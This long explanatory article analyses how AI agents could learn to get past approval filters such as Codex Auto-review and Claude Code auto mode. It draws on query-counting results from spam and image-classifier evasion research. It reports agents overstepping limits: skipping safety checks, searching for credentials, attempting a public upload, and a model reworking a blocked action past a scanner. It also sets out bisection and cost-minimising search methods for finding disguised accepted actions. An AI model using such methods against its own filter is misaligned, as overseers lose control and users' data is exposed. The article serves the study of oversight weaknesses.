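# How agents can learn to evade approval filters from rejection feedback

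## What an approval filter is and what it tells the agent

An approval filter is a rule set or a model that accepts or rejects an AI agent's proposed action before the action runs. The agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, call other programs and send data over a network. It works through a task in many small steps, often for hours and with nobody watching. Most steps are harmless, but a few, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, are irreversible. The usual safeguard used to be a person who approved or denied each risky step. In March and April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered a second model to replace that person.

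Their main reason was that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, but it probably overstates the filter's advantage, because the testers worked in a mock environment where they had nothing of their own to lose.

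The agent receives the filter's verdict on every request. As a side effect, each verdict gives the agent some information about the boundary between what the filter accepts and what it rejects, which the agent can use to correct a fault or to disguise it. Researchers have worked for two decades on the same problem in spam filters and image classifiers, where anyone who can query a classifier often enough can begin to map what it accepts.

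### The approval loop

The agent proposes an action, for example a command with its exact arguments. The filter receives the proposal with some context, usually the user's instructions and part of what the agent has done so far, and returns a verdict. If the filter accepts the action, the action runs. If the filter rejects it, the agent can revise and resubmit it, ask a human, or stop. Some filters give a reason for the rejection. A rejection without a reason is a bare rejection. Each request to the filter is a query, which in the literature on classifiers means one request whose verdict the asker sees.

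Agents seldom stop when an action is blocked. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on programming tasks under increasingly severe operating-system restrictions. Some agents retried a blocked action, some looked for another way and some gave up, but the share of runs that failed by ending early hardly changed, from 2.4% without restrictions to 2.7% under the strictest. A fixed restriction blocks actions mechanically, whereas an approval filter evaluates them, but a refusal from either leaves the agent in much the same position.

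A filter splits all the actions an agent could propose into those it accepts and those it rejects. The line between them is its decision boundary. Ideally it would coincide with the line between acceptable and harmful actions, and in practice it never quite does. Two rates measure the mismatch:

- miss rate *m* = harmful actions accepted ÷ all harmful actions
- false alarm rate *f* = acceptable actions rejected ÷ all acceptable actions

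Developers often publish recall, which is 1 − *m*, instead of the miss rate. An operator who shifts the boundary to catch more harmful actions will usually block more harmless ones too, and an agent that is frequently stopped by false alarms is of little use for long tasks.

### Repair and evasion

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to send a sales report to a partner firm. The agent proposes to upload the file to a shared folder, and the filter correctly rejects the upload because one sheet lists customers' home addresses. The agent might delete that sheet and upload the rest. This is a repair, meaning a revised action that removes what was wrong with the rejected one. Or the agent might leave the addresses in and repackage the file so that the filter no longer detects them. If the filter accepts this upload, the revised action is an evasion, because it got through with the original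 problem still in place.

In both cases the filter's log shows one rejected upload followed by an accepted one, so only someone who opens the file can tell which happened. The agent may not be able to tell either, because a bare rejection doesn't identify the addresses as the problem. It may try a new name, a different format or a smaller file, and settle on whichever version passes.

An agent that takes another route after a rejection is evading the filter only if the revised action still carries the harm that justified the rejection. In the experiments of *LEANGUARD* (2026), some agents responded to a rejection by obtaining a missing confirmation and then reissuing the call, which is a clear case of repair. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs of one agent under their strictest policy and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds that stayed within the policy, such as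 building software from source code when the ready-made version was unavailable.

False alarms blur the distinction between removing a fault and disguising it. If the filter wrongly rejected an upload, there was no fault to remove, and disguising the upload hurts nobody. But the agent has still found a disguise that will work just as well on a file that does contain home addresses.

### Auto-review in Codex

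Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. It works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can read files, edit one directory and run local commands, but by default cannot reach the network. Nothing it does there needs approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent, in place of the user, reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox.

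According to the product's manual, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It returns a verdict with a rationale. After a rejection, Codex passes the rationale to the main agent and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. This instruction tells the agent to repair its plan rather than evade the reviewer. Because the agent may not obey, OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and cuts a run short after repeated rejections.

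In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer accepted 713 and rejected 7. After those 7 rejections, Codex continued by a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. The ratios vary with the task and the settings, but an agent in ordinary use evidently receives about a hundred acceptances for every rejection. OpenAI classes the 4 continuations as safer alternatives, and they may well be, but a count of runs that continued after a rejection would also include any successful evasions.

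Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted by moving data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It caught 99.3% of prompt injection attacks, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent reads, when the attacks involved running foreign code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block. In real traffic the reviewer accepted 99.1% of requests. Nearly all ordinary requests are acceptable, so its false alarm rate is at most about 0.9%.

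Alongside these numbers, OpenAI warns that Auto-review offers no protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model could submit a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no reviewer checks its actions.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a different kind of filter. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, describes three tiers. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run freely, and so do edits inside the project folder. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block each action.

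This classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and little else. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent's arguments cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because hostile instructions tend to enter through them. The classifier loses some context as a result. For example, if the agent names a job to cancel, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

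The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage, tuned to err toward blocking, gives a yes or no without any reasoning. Only the actions that it flags go on to a slower stage, which reasons step by step and clears most of the false alarms. Anthropic published these rates for the March version:

| | False alarms, real traffic (10,000 actions) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic data theft (1,000) |
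|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage makes the filter tolerable to use but also lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague remark by the user as consent. Later figures are better but come from a different test, in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

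When the filter rejects a tool call, the agent receives the rejection as the call's result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. The rejection also includes a reason, but according to Anthropic's documentation, by November 2026 the reason in most sessions was only the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". After repeated rejections, the system asks the user, if one is available.

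The published rates allow a rough estimate of how evasions and repairs mix. Let *r* be the share of an agent's revised actions that are repairs, and let the rest keep their fault. Among the revisions that the filter accepts, the share of evasions is then

(1 − *r*)*m* ÷ [(1 − *r*)*m* + *r*(1 − *f*)].

With *m* = 0.17, *f* = 0.004 and half of all revisions genuine repairs, about 15% of accepted revisions are evasions. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic did not measure the filter's miss rate on actions that an agent had reworked after a rejection, and such actions have already changed in response to the filter. If the filter missed half of the evasions, they would make up a third of the revisions it accepted.

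Approval filters are now in mainstream use. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for new interactive terminal sessions of Claude Code on every plan. The filters are also used outside programming. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before the company's always-on personal agents act.

### Evasion without intent to deceive

An agent can evade a filter without being malicious or deceitful. Both companies built their filters largely to catch a more ordinary failure. Anthropic calls it overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal and is working toward it, but takes a step the user never authorised. Trębacz and colleagues trace the pressure to evade a filter to how developers optimise the main agent to finish the task, which makes an approval boundary "just another obstacle to overcome".

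An agent can learn to evade a filter without planning to. After a rejection, it generates alternatives, tries one, and keeps it if the filter accepts, without checking why the filter accepted. If fixing the problem takes real work and evading the filter takes only a small change of wording, the agent will probably find the evasion first and stop searching. Anthropic's incident log records agents taking similar first steps, though they were getting around errors or failed checks, not the approval filter. When a deployment failed a safety check, an agent ran it again with a flag that skips the check. Another agent met a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

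How often agents take unauthorised actions depends heavily on whether the user has stated what they may do. The benchmark in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) consists of 500 harmless tasks. On paired scenarios, removing the explicit statement of what the agent may do raised Claude Code's rate of unauthorised actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. *SNARE* (2026) found such actions in 19.5% of runs across a range of agents and models, but this figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday work because the method steers runs toward the scenarios most likely to provoke them. Both studies count unauthorised actions in general, so evasions after a rejection can only be part of each total.

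OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of the narrower kind. During internal use, a security scanner blocked an action by a model built for very long tasks, and the model reworked the action to get past the scanner. It disclosed this in both its comments to the user and its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that a model working over long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots while pursuing its goal, and it paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents.

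### Three routes from verdict to behaviour

An agent can learn from verdicts within the current session, through stored memory, or through training. Within a session, a rejection becomes part of the text that the model reads before choosing its next step, and it can influence every later proposal until the session ends or the text leaves the model's context window.

Stored memory carries verdicts from one session to the next. Codex keeps transcripts of its Auto-review sessions on the user's disk by default, and OpenAI suggests that users ask Codex to analyse them before changing a policy. Claude Code's default rules let the agent read its own transcripts but not alter them. There are good reasons for both arrangements, but an agent that reads these transcripts starts work with verdicts from many earlier sessions in its context.

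Training has the most far-reaching effect because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If an approval filter is running during those attempts and a rejection makes a task harder to finish, runs that get past the filter score higher on average. Fixing the problem behind a rejection and evading the filter earn the same reward unless something else in the scoring distinguishes them. Any habit of evasion learned this way can persist even if the model remembers none of the filter's verdicts, and every copy of the model will have it.

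## How much accept and reject verdicts can reveal

An agent that learns from verdicts cannot learn more about the filter than they contain, whether it learns within a session, through stored memory or in training. Information theory sets this limit, while learning theory gives the number of verdicts needed, which depends heavily on the goal. Reverse engineering, or reconstructing the filter's decision rule, can take an astronomical number of queries even where a thousand are enough to find one good evasion.

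### Bits per verdict

The unit of information is the bit. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, and an answer that the asker could largely predict carries less. If a filter rejects a share *p* of requests, and the agent has no other clue to the outcome, the average verdict carries

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is the binary entropy of *p*. It equals 1 at *p* = 0.5, falls to 0.47 at *p* = 0.1, and is 0 for a filter that accepts everything or rejects everything.

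In the Codex snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published, the reviewer rejected 7 of 720 requests. At that rate, a verdict carries *H*(7/720), or about 0.08 bit, on average, so all 720 carry at most about 57 bits. Most of that comes from the rejections, which carry about 6.7 bits each because they are so rare, while an acceptance carries about 0.014. An agent that does ordinary work and seldom meets a rejection therefore learns very little about the filter. If it chose requests that were equally likely to be accepted or rejected, 57 of them could give it as much information as those 720.

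The true figure is probably well below 57 bits, because an agent can often foresee a rejection. If the reviewer refuses a request to upload a file of passwords, the agent learns almost nothing. Even so, 57 bits would in principle be enough to identify one rule among 2⁵⁷, or about 140 quadrillion.

A small amount of information can also have a large effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, proves that choosing one of *N* fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, so a choice among eight training runs conveys at most 3 bits. The paper adds that this does not limit how much the choice improves the result, since a single bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. Similarly, an agent that has prepared two versions of an upload, exactly one of which would pass, needs only one verdict to find out which.

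*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) examines searches in which a language model proposes candidates and a benchmark scores them. It derives a bound on how misleading the scores can be, which depends on the number of bits the feedback channel can carry, whatever the model's strategy or intentions. With ten rounds of one-bit feedback and only three test configurations, the bound is wider than the whole range of possible scores, so it guarantees nothing. A test that small can't rule out that the model exploited the feedback, though this isn't evidence that it did. The analysis also fits an agent that evades a filter without meaning to, because selection by verdicts works the same way with or without a plan.

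### Halving the possibilities

An agent can collect close to one bit per query by bisection. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives the example of a fraud filter that rates each transaction's risk between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the rating is below a hidden threshold. A query at 0.5 shows which half contains the threshold, a query in the middle of that half shows which quarter, and so on. Locating the threshold to within *ε* takes about log₂(1/*ε*) queries, or 10 for one part in a thousand and 20 for one part in a million. Someone who sees only the verdicts on ordinary transactions needs on the order of 1/*ε* verdicts, because few ordinary transactions fall close to the threshold.

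Agents may meet thresholds of this kind wherever a filter's decision depends on a quantity, such as the number of records a command would delete. An agent can benefit from bisection without planning it, because it usually follows a rejection with a similar but milder request. The verdict on a request near the boundary is harder to predict than the verdict on routine work, so it carries more information.

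Some filters have a third answer and refer a request to a human. Gaikwad compared referring requests at random, which gives an agent no information about the boundary, with referring exactly the borderline requests, which shows the agent that the boundary is near. Up to logarithmic factors, borderline referrals reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary to within an error *ε* from *d*/*ε*, in the worst case, to *d* log(1/*ε*). Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how varied the possible filters are by the largest number of requests that they can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For a single threshold, borderline referrals don't give this advantage, because accept and reject verdicts already allow bisection. Referring borderline requests is still the better defence against an agent that knows the boundary and is looking for an accepted action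 right next to it, so no single referral policy is best against both kinds of agent.

Most rules are more complicated than a threshold. Suppose an agent has narrowed the filter's rule down to *N* candidates. There are at most 2^*q* possible sequences of *q* verdicts, and the agent can tell the candidates apart only if each one produces a different sequence. It therefore needs at least log₂ *N* queries in the worst case to identify the right rule, or 20 for a million candidates.

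A search can come closer to this minimum the more evenly its queries divide the remaining candidates. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analysed the strategy of always choosing the most even split. It works well if the searcher already has one accepted and one rejected query and can move from one to the other in steps so small that each changes the verdict of only one candidate rule. At some step, half of the remaining candidates accept the query and half reject it, so submitting that query eliminates half of them. In this case, Nowak's theorem guarantees that the search identifies the correct rule among a million candidates within 35 queries.

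In other cases, no query splits the candidates evenly. If each of the million candidates rejects a single action that all the others accept, each acceptance eliminates only one candidate, and the search can take 999,999 queries.

### The cheapest accepted action

An agent trying to finish a task needs to learn only enough of a filter's rule to find a usable version that passes. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) develops a theory based on this point, with spam as its main example. When a filter blocks the message that sells best, the spammer looks for the accepted message that loses the least appeal. The paper calls this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, although solving it does not require recovering the whole rule.

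In their framework, an instance *x* is a list of *n* features, for example which words a message contains. The searcher may query any instance, and starts with one that the classifier rejects and one that it accepts. A cost function *a*(*x*) measures how much worse *x* serves the searcher than the ideal instance *x**. In the simplest version the costs of the separate changes add up:

*a*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *x*ᵢ*|

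where *aᵢ* is the price of changing feature *i* by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the smallest value of *a*(*x*) among all instances that the classifier accepts. A search succeeds within a factor *k* if it always finds an accepted instance that costs at most *k* × MAC. It counts as efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in *n* and in the length of the descriptions of the rule and the two starting instances.

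For an approval filter, the ideal instance is the agent's original proposal, and the cost is the usefulness a revision loses or the work it adds. The framework doesn't distinguish repair from evasion. If the filter never missed a harmful action, every accepted revision would be a repair, and the search would find the least disruptive one. Each kind of harmful action the filter misses adds evasions to the accepted actions, and these often have a lower cost than repairs because they keep more of the original plan. So the filter's miss rate largely determines whether an agent that minimises cost repairs its action or disguises it.

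An agent can learn some rules completely with few queries. Suppose an upload has *n* yes/no features and the filter rejects it only when a certain combination of them is present, say a recipient outside the company and a sheet titled "customers". The agent starts from a rejected upload and changes one feature at a time, restoring it before changing the next. If a change leads to acceptance, that feature is part of the combination. After *n* queries the agent knows the whole rule. No method could do better, because the rejected upload leaves about 2^*n* possible combinations, and telling them apart takes about log₂ 2^*n* = *n* accept/reject verdicts. In this example the agent could then repair the upload by sending the file to a colleague instead, or evade the filter by renaming the sheet and sending the same home addresses to the outsider. If the filter rejects on any of several combinations,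 each made up of at most *k* features that must be present, learning them takes on the order of *n*^*k* queries.

Other rules can't be searched efficiently. Lowd and Meek considered a classifier with *n* yes/no features that accepts only two of the 2^*n* possible instances, where the searcher starts with the less desirable one and has to find the other. Nearly every query returns the expected rejection, which gives the searcher almost no information. The searcher can only try instances one by one, and with 30 features there are about a billion. A filter that accepted only a few fixed commands would be almost as hard to search. It would also be nearly useless to an agent with varied work, which is why the filters in Codex and Claude Code accept far more.

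Lowd and Meek's main results concern linear classifiers, which many spam filters used. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and rejects the instance if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features are continuous, the searcher starts with the rejected instance and changes one feature at a time to match the accepted one until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must therefore affect the verdict. Bisection along that feature brings the searcher close to the boundary, and from there the searcher finds how far each other feature must move to flip the verdict, which gives its relative weight. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. For any *ε* above zero, the method finds an accepted instance whose cost is within a factor 1 + *ε* of the minimum, using polynomially many queries.

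Yes/no features are harder. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But Lowd and Meek proved that if all changes count equally, a searcher can find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from an accepted instance and lists its differences from the ideal one. It undoes any difference that it can without losing the acceptance, then tries to replace two differences with one, and repeats until nothing more works. If an accepted instance with fewer than half as many differences existed, at least one of its changes could replace two of the current ones, and the search would not have stopped. In tests on spam filters, the disguises never used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. The searcher can thus find a good disguise without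 learning large parts of the rule.

### Evasion without reconstructing the boundary

Many classifiers, unlike linear ones, have boundaries that are not flat. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose accepted or rejected instances form a convex set, which contains the entire line segment between any two of its members. One example is an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour.

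Suppose the rejected set is convex, there are *D* continuous features, and the costs of separate changes add up. The searcher picks a budget *C* and tests the 2*D* instances that use all of it to raise or lower a single feature. These instances are the corners of the region within reach of that budget. If the classifier rejects every corner, it must also reject everything between them because the rejected set is convex, so the cheapest accepted instance must cost more than *C*. If it accepts a corner, the searcher has an accepted instance that costs *C* and can try a smaller budget.

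Bisection on the budget does the rest. If the searcher's first upper and lower limits on the minimal cost differ by a factor *G*, coming within a factor 1 + *ε* of the minimum takes

*L* = log₂ [log₂ *G* ÷ log₂(1 + *ε*)]

rounds, rounded up, and at most 2*DL* queries. With 100 features, *G* = 1,024 and *ε* = 0.5, *L* is 5 and the search needs at most 1,000 queries. A refined version reduces the number to the order of *L* + *D*√*L*. In a longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), the same researchers prove that in the worst case no method can manage with fewer than *D* queries or fewer than *L*, so the refined search is close to the best possible.

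An agent can evade a filter without mapping its whole boundary. The search concentrates near the crossing that requires the smallest change to the input and leaves the classifier's behaviour elsewhere unknown. Mapping a convex boundary in general takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with *D*, so an operator can't rule out evasion by showing that nobody can reconstruct the filter.

A polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. When the accepted set is the convex one, checking the corners is no longer enough, and Nelson and colleagues use a randomised search that needs on the order of *D*⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 features, *D*⁵ is 10 billion.

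The measure of cost matters as much as the shape of the boundary. If cost is the ordinary straight-line distance from the ideal instance, small changes spread over many features become cheap, and a searcher has too many directions to check. For a convex rejected set, Nelson and colleagues prove that any method then needs, in the worst case, at least

[(1 + *ε*)² ÷ ((1 + *ε*)² − 1)]^((*D* − 2)/2)

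queries. With 100 features and *ε* = 0.5 this is more than 3 trillion, against 1,000 when costs simply add up. An operator can take little comfort from the larger number, because the agent's task determines what a change costs and the operator has no say in it.

### Copying a rule from ordinary verdicts

In the searches described so far, the agent chooses its queries. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that an observer can copy the whole rule without choosing any queries if the defender's rule comes from an efficiently learnable class. A class of rules is learnable if some algorithm, given labelled examples from any source, finds with probability at least 1 − *δ* a rule whose error is within *ε* of the best in the class. It is efficiently learnable if the number of examples and the computing time needed grow only polynomially in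 1/*ε* and 1/*δ*.

The theorem is that if the defender can learn a rule efficiently, an observer can efficiently reverse engineer it to any desired accuracy. To prove this, let *h* be the defender's rule. The observer collects ordinary requests and labels each request *x* with the filter's verdict, *h*(*x*), instead of the true answer. Because *h* belongs to the class of rules being learned and matches every verdict, the smallest error in the class is 0. The defender's algorithm works for any source of examples, so the observer can run it on these labeled requests. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it returns a rule that disagrees with *h* on at most a share *ε* of requests.

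Vorobeychik and Li tested the idea on classifiers they had trained on emails from the energy company Enron. An observer who used the defender's type of algorithm could copy both kinds of classifier they tried, and copied the better learner more accurately. They therefore call a good learning algorithm a double-edged sword. The theorem applies to boundaries of any shape, but it is consistent with the exponential number of queries needed to map a convex boundary, because it covers only rules that the defender could learn efficiently and only errors on the kind of requests that the filter ordinarily receives.

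The second restriction matters a lot for approval filters. In the Codex snapshot, a copy that accepted every request would agree with the reviewer 99% of the time but never predict a rejection. A useful copy must be right about the rare requests near the boundary, so *ε* has to be far below 1%.

A candidate rule that disagrees with the filter on more than a fraction *ε* of ordinary requests has at most a (1 − *ε*)^*m* chance of matching *m* verdicts in a row. With a million candidates and *ε* = 0.001, about 17,000 verdicts are enough to eliminate every such candidate with 95% confidence. If the agent can always find a query that splits the remaining candidates fairly evenly, 20 to 35 queries could identify the rule exactly. At the rate in the Codex snapshot, an agent would have to take more than 230,000 actions to collect 17,000 verdicts. One session is unlikely to supply that many verdicts,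 but a training run or a large store of past transcripts could.

### From spam filters to agents

These theorems assume that the searcher knows the features, can query freely and faces a fixed, deterministic classifier. None of these conditions holds fully for agents, and some differences make evasion harder while others make it easier.

A spammer can guess that a filter looks at words, but a language model that reviews an agent's actions has no comparable list of features. It reads a command together with part of the conversation, and nobody can say what *D* is or whether the accepted actions form a roughly convex set. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that a real searcher may know only some of the features and has to submit real objects, such as emails, instead of arbitrary points in feature space. The polynomial bounds therefore do not give a number of queries for Codex or Claude Code.

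Although no command lies halfway between deleting a folder and listing its contents, an agent can often turn a rejected action into an accepted one through a series of small edits, and it can use bisection on that series. It first tests the middle version. Whatever the verdict, one half of the series still begins with a rejection and ends with an acceptance, so the agent can repeat the test on that half. For a series of 64 edits, 6 queries are enough to find two neighbouring versions with opposite verdicts. This works for any fixed deterministic filter, however complicated, provided that the agent can actually propose every version. However, it finds only one place where the verdict changes. The accepted version may no longer do what the agent was trying to do, and if the edits removed the original fault, the agent has fixed the action rather than evaded the filter.

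A spammer can send test messages to their own account, where an accepted message does no harm and costs almost nothing. But when an approval filter accepts an agent's action, the action runs, so an agent can't test whether the filter would let it delete a database without risking the deletion. Codex also ends a run after several rejections. However, Lowd and Meek's guarantees cover a more demanding goal than most agents have, because an agent seldom needs the accepted action it would most prefer and can stop searching at the first one that completes the task.

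The filter's verdicts can also vary. Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review as a system that gives up determinism for expressivity, and the same request may not always receive the same verdict. Random variation slows a search but does not necessarily stop it, as Nowak shows for verdicts that are right more often than not. Context is probably the greater difficulty. The Codex reviewer considers the user's wishes and may approve a risky action the user has explicitly requested. A command rejected in one conversation may therefore be acceptable in another, so an agent that generalises from one verdict can easily draw the wrong lesson.

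An agent, however, starts with a good deal more knowledge than the searchers in the theorems, who know only what family the rule belongs to. OpenAI publishes the Auto-review policy in Codex's open-source repository, although companies and users can customise it, and its manual lists the main things the reviewer should block, such as sending private data to untrusted destinations or weakening security broadly. An agent that has never seen the policy can guess most of that list from general knowledge.

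Good guesses greatly reduce the number of verdicts an agent needs. Suppose the filter rejects the sales report without giving a reason, and the agent considers four explanations: the home addresses, with probability 1/2; the outside recipient, 1/4; the file's size, 1/8; and its format, 1/8. If exactly one of them is correct and the agent can test each separately, starting with the most likely, it will find the cause after 1.75 queries on average. This equals the entropy of its guesses in bits, so no other order of questions would do better on average. The first test, removing the addresses, would also be a repair.

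Knowing the written policy helps an agent less in finding an evasion. The policy describes where the boundary should be, but misses come from how a model applies it to a particular request. For example, no published rule would have led an agent to expect that Claude Code's classifier would sometimes mistake a vague remark for consent. The agent would have to discover such a weakness from verdicts, or guess it from its experience of how language models read a conversation.

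## What searches against real classifiers have needed

Since 2004, researchers have measured how many queries a searcher needs to get past working classifiers. Early searches against spam filters took thousands or tens of thousands, while one search against Android malware detectors in 2026 averaged fewer than ten. The numbers don't form a single trend because the classifiers and the searchers' goals differ. Much of the drop comes from what the searcher knows before sending the first query.

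### Spam filters in 2004 and 2005

In 2004, statistical spam filters added up the weights of a message's words, so a spammer could try to disguise a message by adding innocent words. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* describes two tests of this idea that Graham-Cumming presented that year, both on the filter POPFile. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message without receiving feedback, and only 0.04% of the modified messages got through.

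In the second test, each message contained a web bug, a remote image that showed him whether the message had arrived. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second filter on the words he had added to it. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the user's filter. He judged the method effective but impractical, and a user could defeat it by turning off remote images.

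The method was slow because nearly every verdict was a predictable rejection. If random words succeeded as rarely in the second test as in the first, the verdicts on 10,000 messages included about four acceptances and provided at most about 51 bits of information.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), pointed out the same weakness and designed searches that avoid it. They trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 user-labelled Hotmail messages and set both to a false alarm rate of 10%. Then they used the filters' weights to estimate how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

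For a spammer without feedback, the choice of added words mattered a great deal. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Common English words helped, but a spammer would have needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. The best lists held words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam. A spammer needed 112 such words from news articles to get past naive Bayes, and 149 from Usenet discussions to get past maximum entropy. But getting past maximum entropy with the news list took 735 words, and a spammer without feedback could not tell which list suited which filter.

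With feedback, the searcher first changes a message one word at a time until the filter only just rejects it. The searcher then adds each dictionary word to that message in turn, and counts a word as good if the filter accepts the result. A longer version also ranks the good words by testing which can outweigh a word typical of spam.

| | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
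|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The paper's summary puts the number of words needed at 150 or fewer without feedback and 30 with it. Reaching 30 took more than 60,000 queries, but most of the benefit came much earlier. Against naive Bayes, about 3,000 queries nearly halved the list, and each further word saved took almost 2,000 more. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, yet nine words were enough to defeat it. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well it would withstand a search.

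Whether 60,000 queries is a lot depends on how often the spammer can reuse the result. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for finding a word list that gets 10 million messages past a filter. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many.

In the spam experiment of their other 2005 paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek tried to disguise one particular message with close to the fewest possible word changes, a more demanding goal. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median search took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With only 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000. The disguises were only a little worse, with the median number of changed words rising from 10 to 12 against maximum entropy and from 23 to at most 34 against naive Bayes. A random set of 1,000 words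 worked as well as the most common ones, so the saving came from having fewer words to consider.

Those medians exclude the runs that never found a usable starting point, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. The slowest run took almost 6.5 million queries. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected domain knowledge to reduce the number of queries considerably.

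### Image classifiers that return only a label

Image classifiers became the main test case for searches of this kind. The searcher starts with an image that the classifier labels correctly and looks for the smallest change that produces a different label. The classifier returns only the label, with no score to show whether a change moved the image closer to the boundary between labels.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) shows that the leading searches all combine the same two operations. One measures the distance to the boundary along a single direction, which specifies how much to raise or lower each pixel relative to the others. The searcher changes the image in that direction until the label flips, then bisects between the original and changed images, which typically takes about 10 queries.

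The other operation checks a single point and takes one query. Suppose the boundary lies at distance 5 in the current direction. The searcher picks a slightly different direction and queries the image at distance 5 along it. If the label has changed there, the boundary is at least as close in the new direction, and the searcher can continue from there. By repeating these steps, the searcher finds directions in which a smaller and smaller change is enough to change the label.

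Debenedetti and colleagues ran five such searches against the same classifier, a ResNet-50 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They counted queries until the median change was down to a fixed size:

| Search | Measure of change | Median total queries | Share spent measuring distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | straight-line distance | 9,731 | 98% |
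| Boundary | straight-line distance | 4,555 | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | straight-line distance | 2,873 | 23% |
| HopSkipJump | straight-line distance | 1,752 | 7% |
| HopSkipJump | largest change to any pixel | 3,591 | 8% |
| RayS | largest change to any pixel | 328 | 64% |

The two measures of change are different norms, so results under one can't be compared directly with results under the other. RayS's 328 queries should be compared with HopSkipJump's 3,591, which is about eleven times as many, and not with its 1,752. Boundary, the oldest of these searches, originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Its much lower figure in the table is for the median image and a fixed, fairly generous target.

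The searches that share a measure differ mainly in how they choose the next direction. Boundary tries small random changes of direction and keeps those that help. OPT estimates the direction in which the distance falls fastest by measuring the distance along many random directions, each of which requires a full bisection. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump replace most of those bisections with single checks. A check is less precise than a bisection but uses fewer queries, so the searcher can make many more of them.

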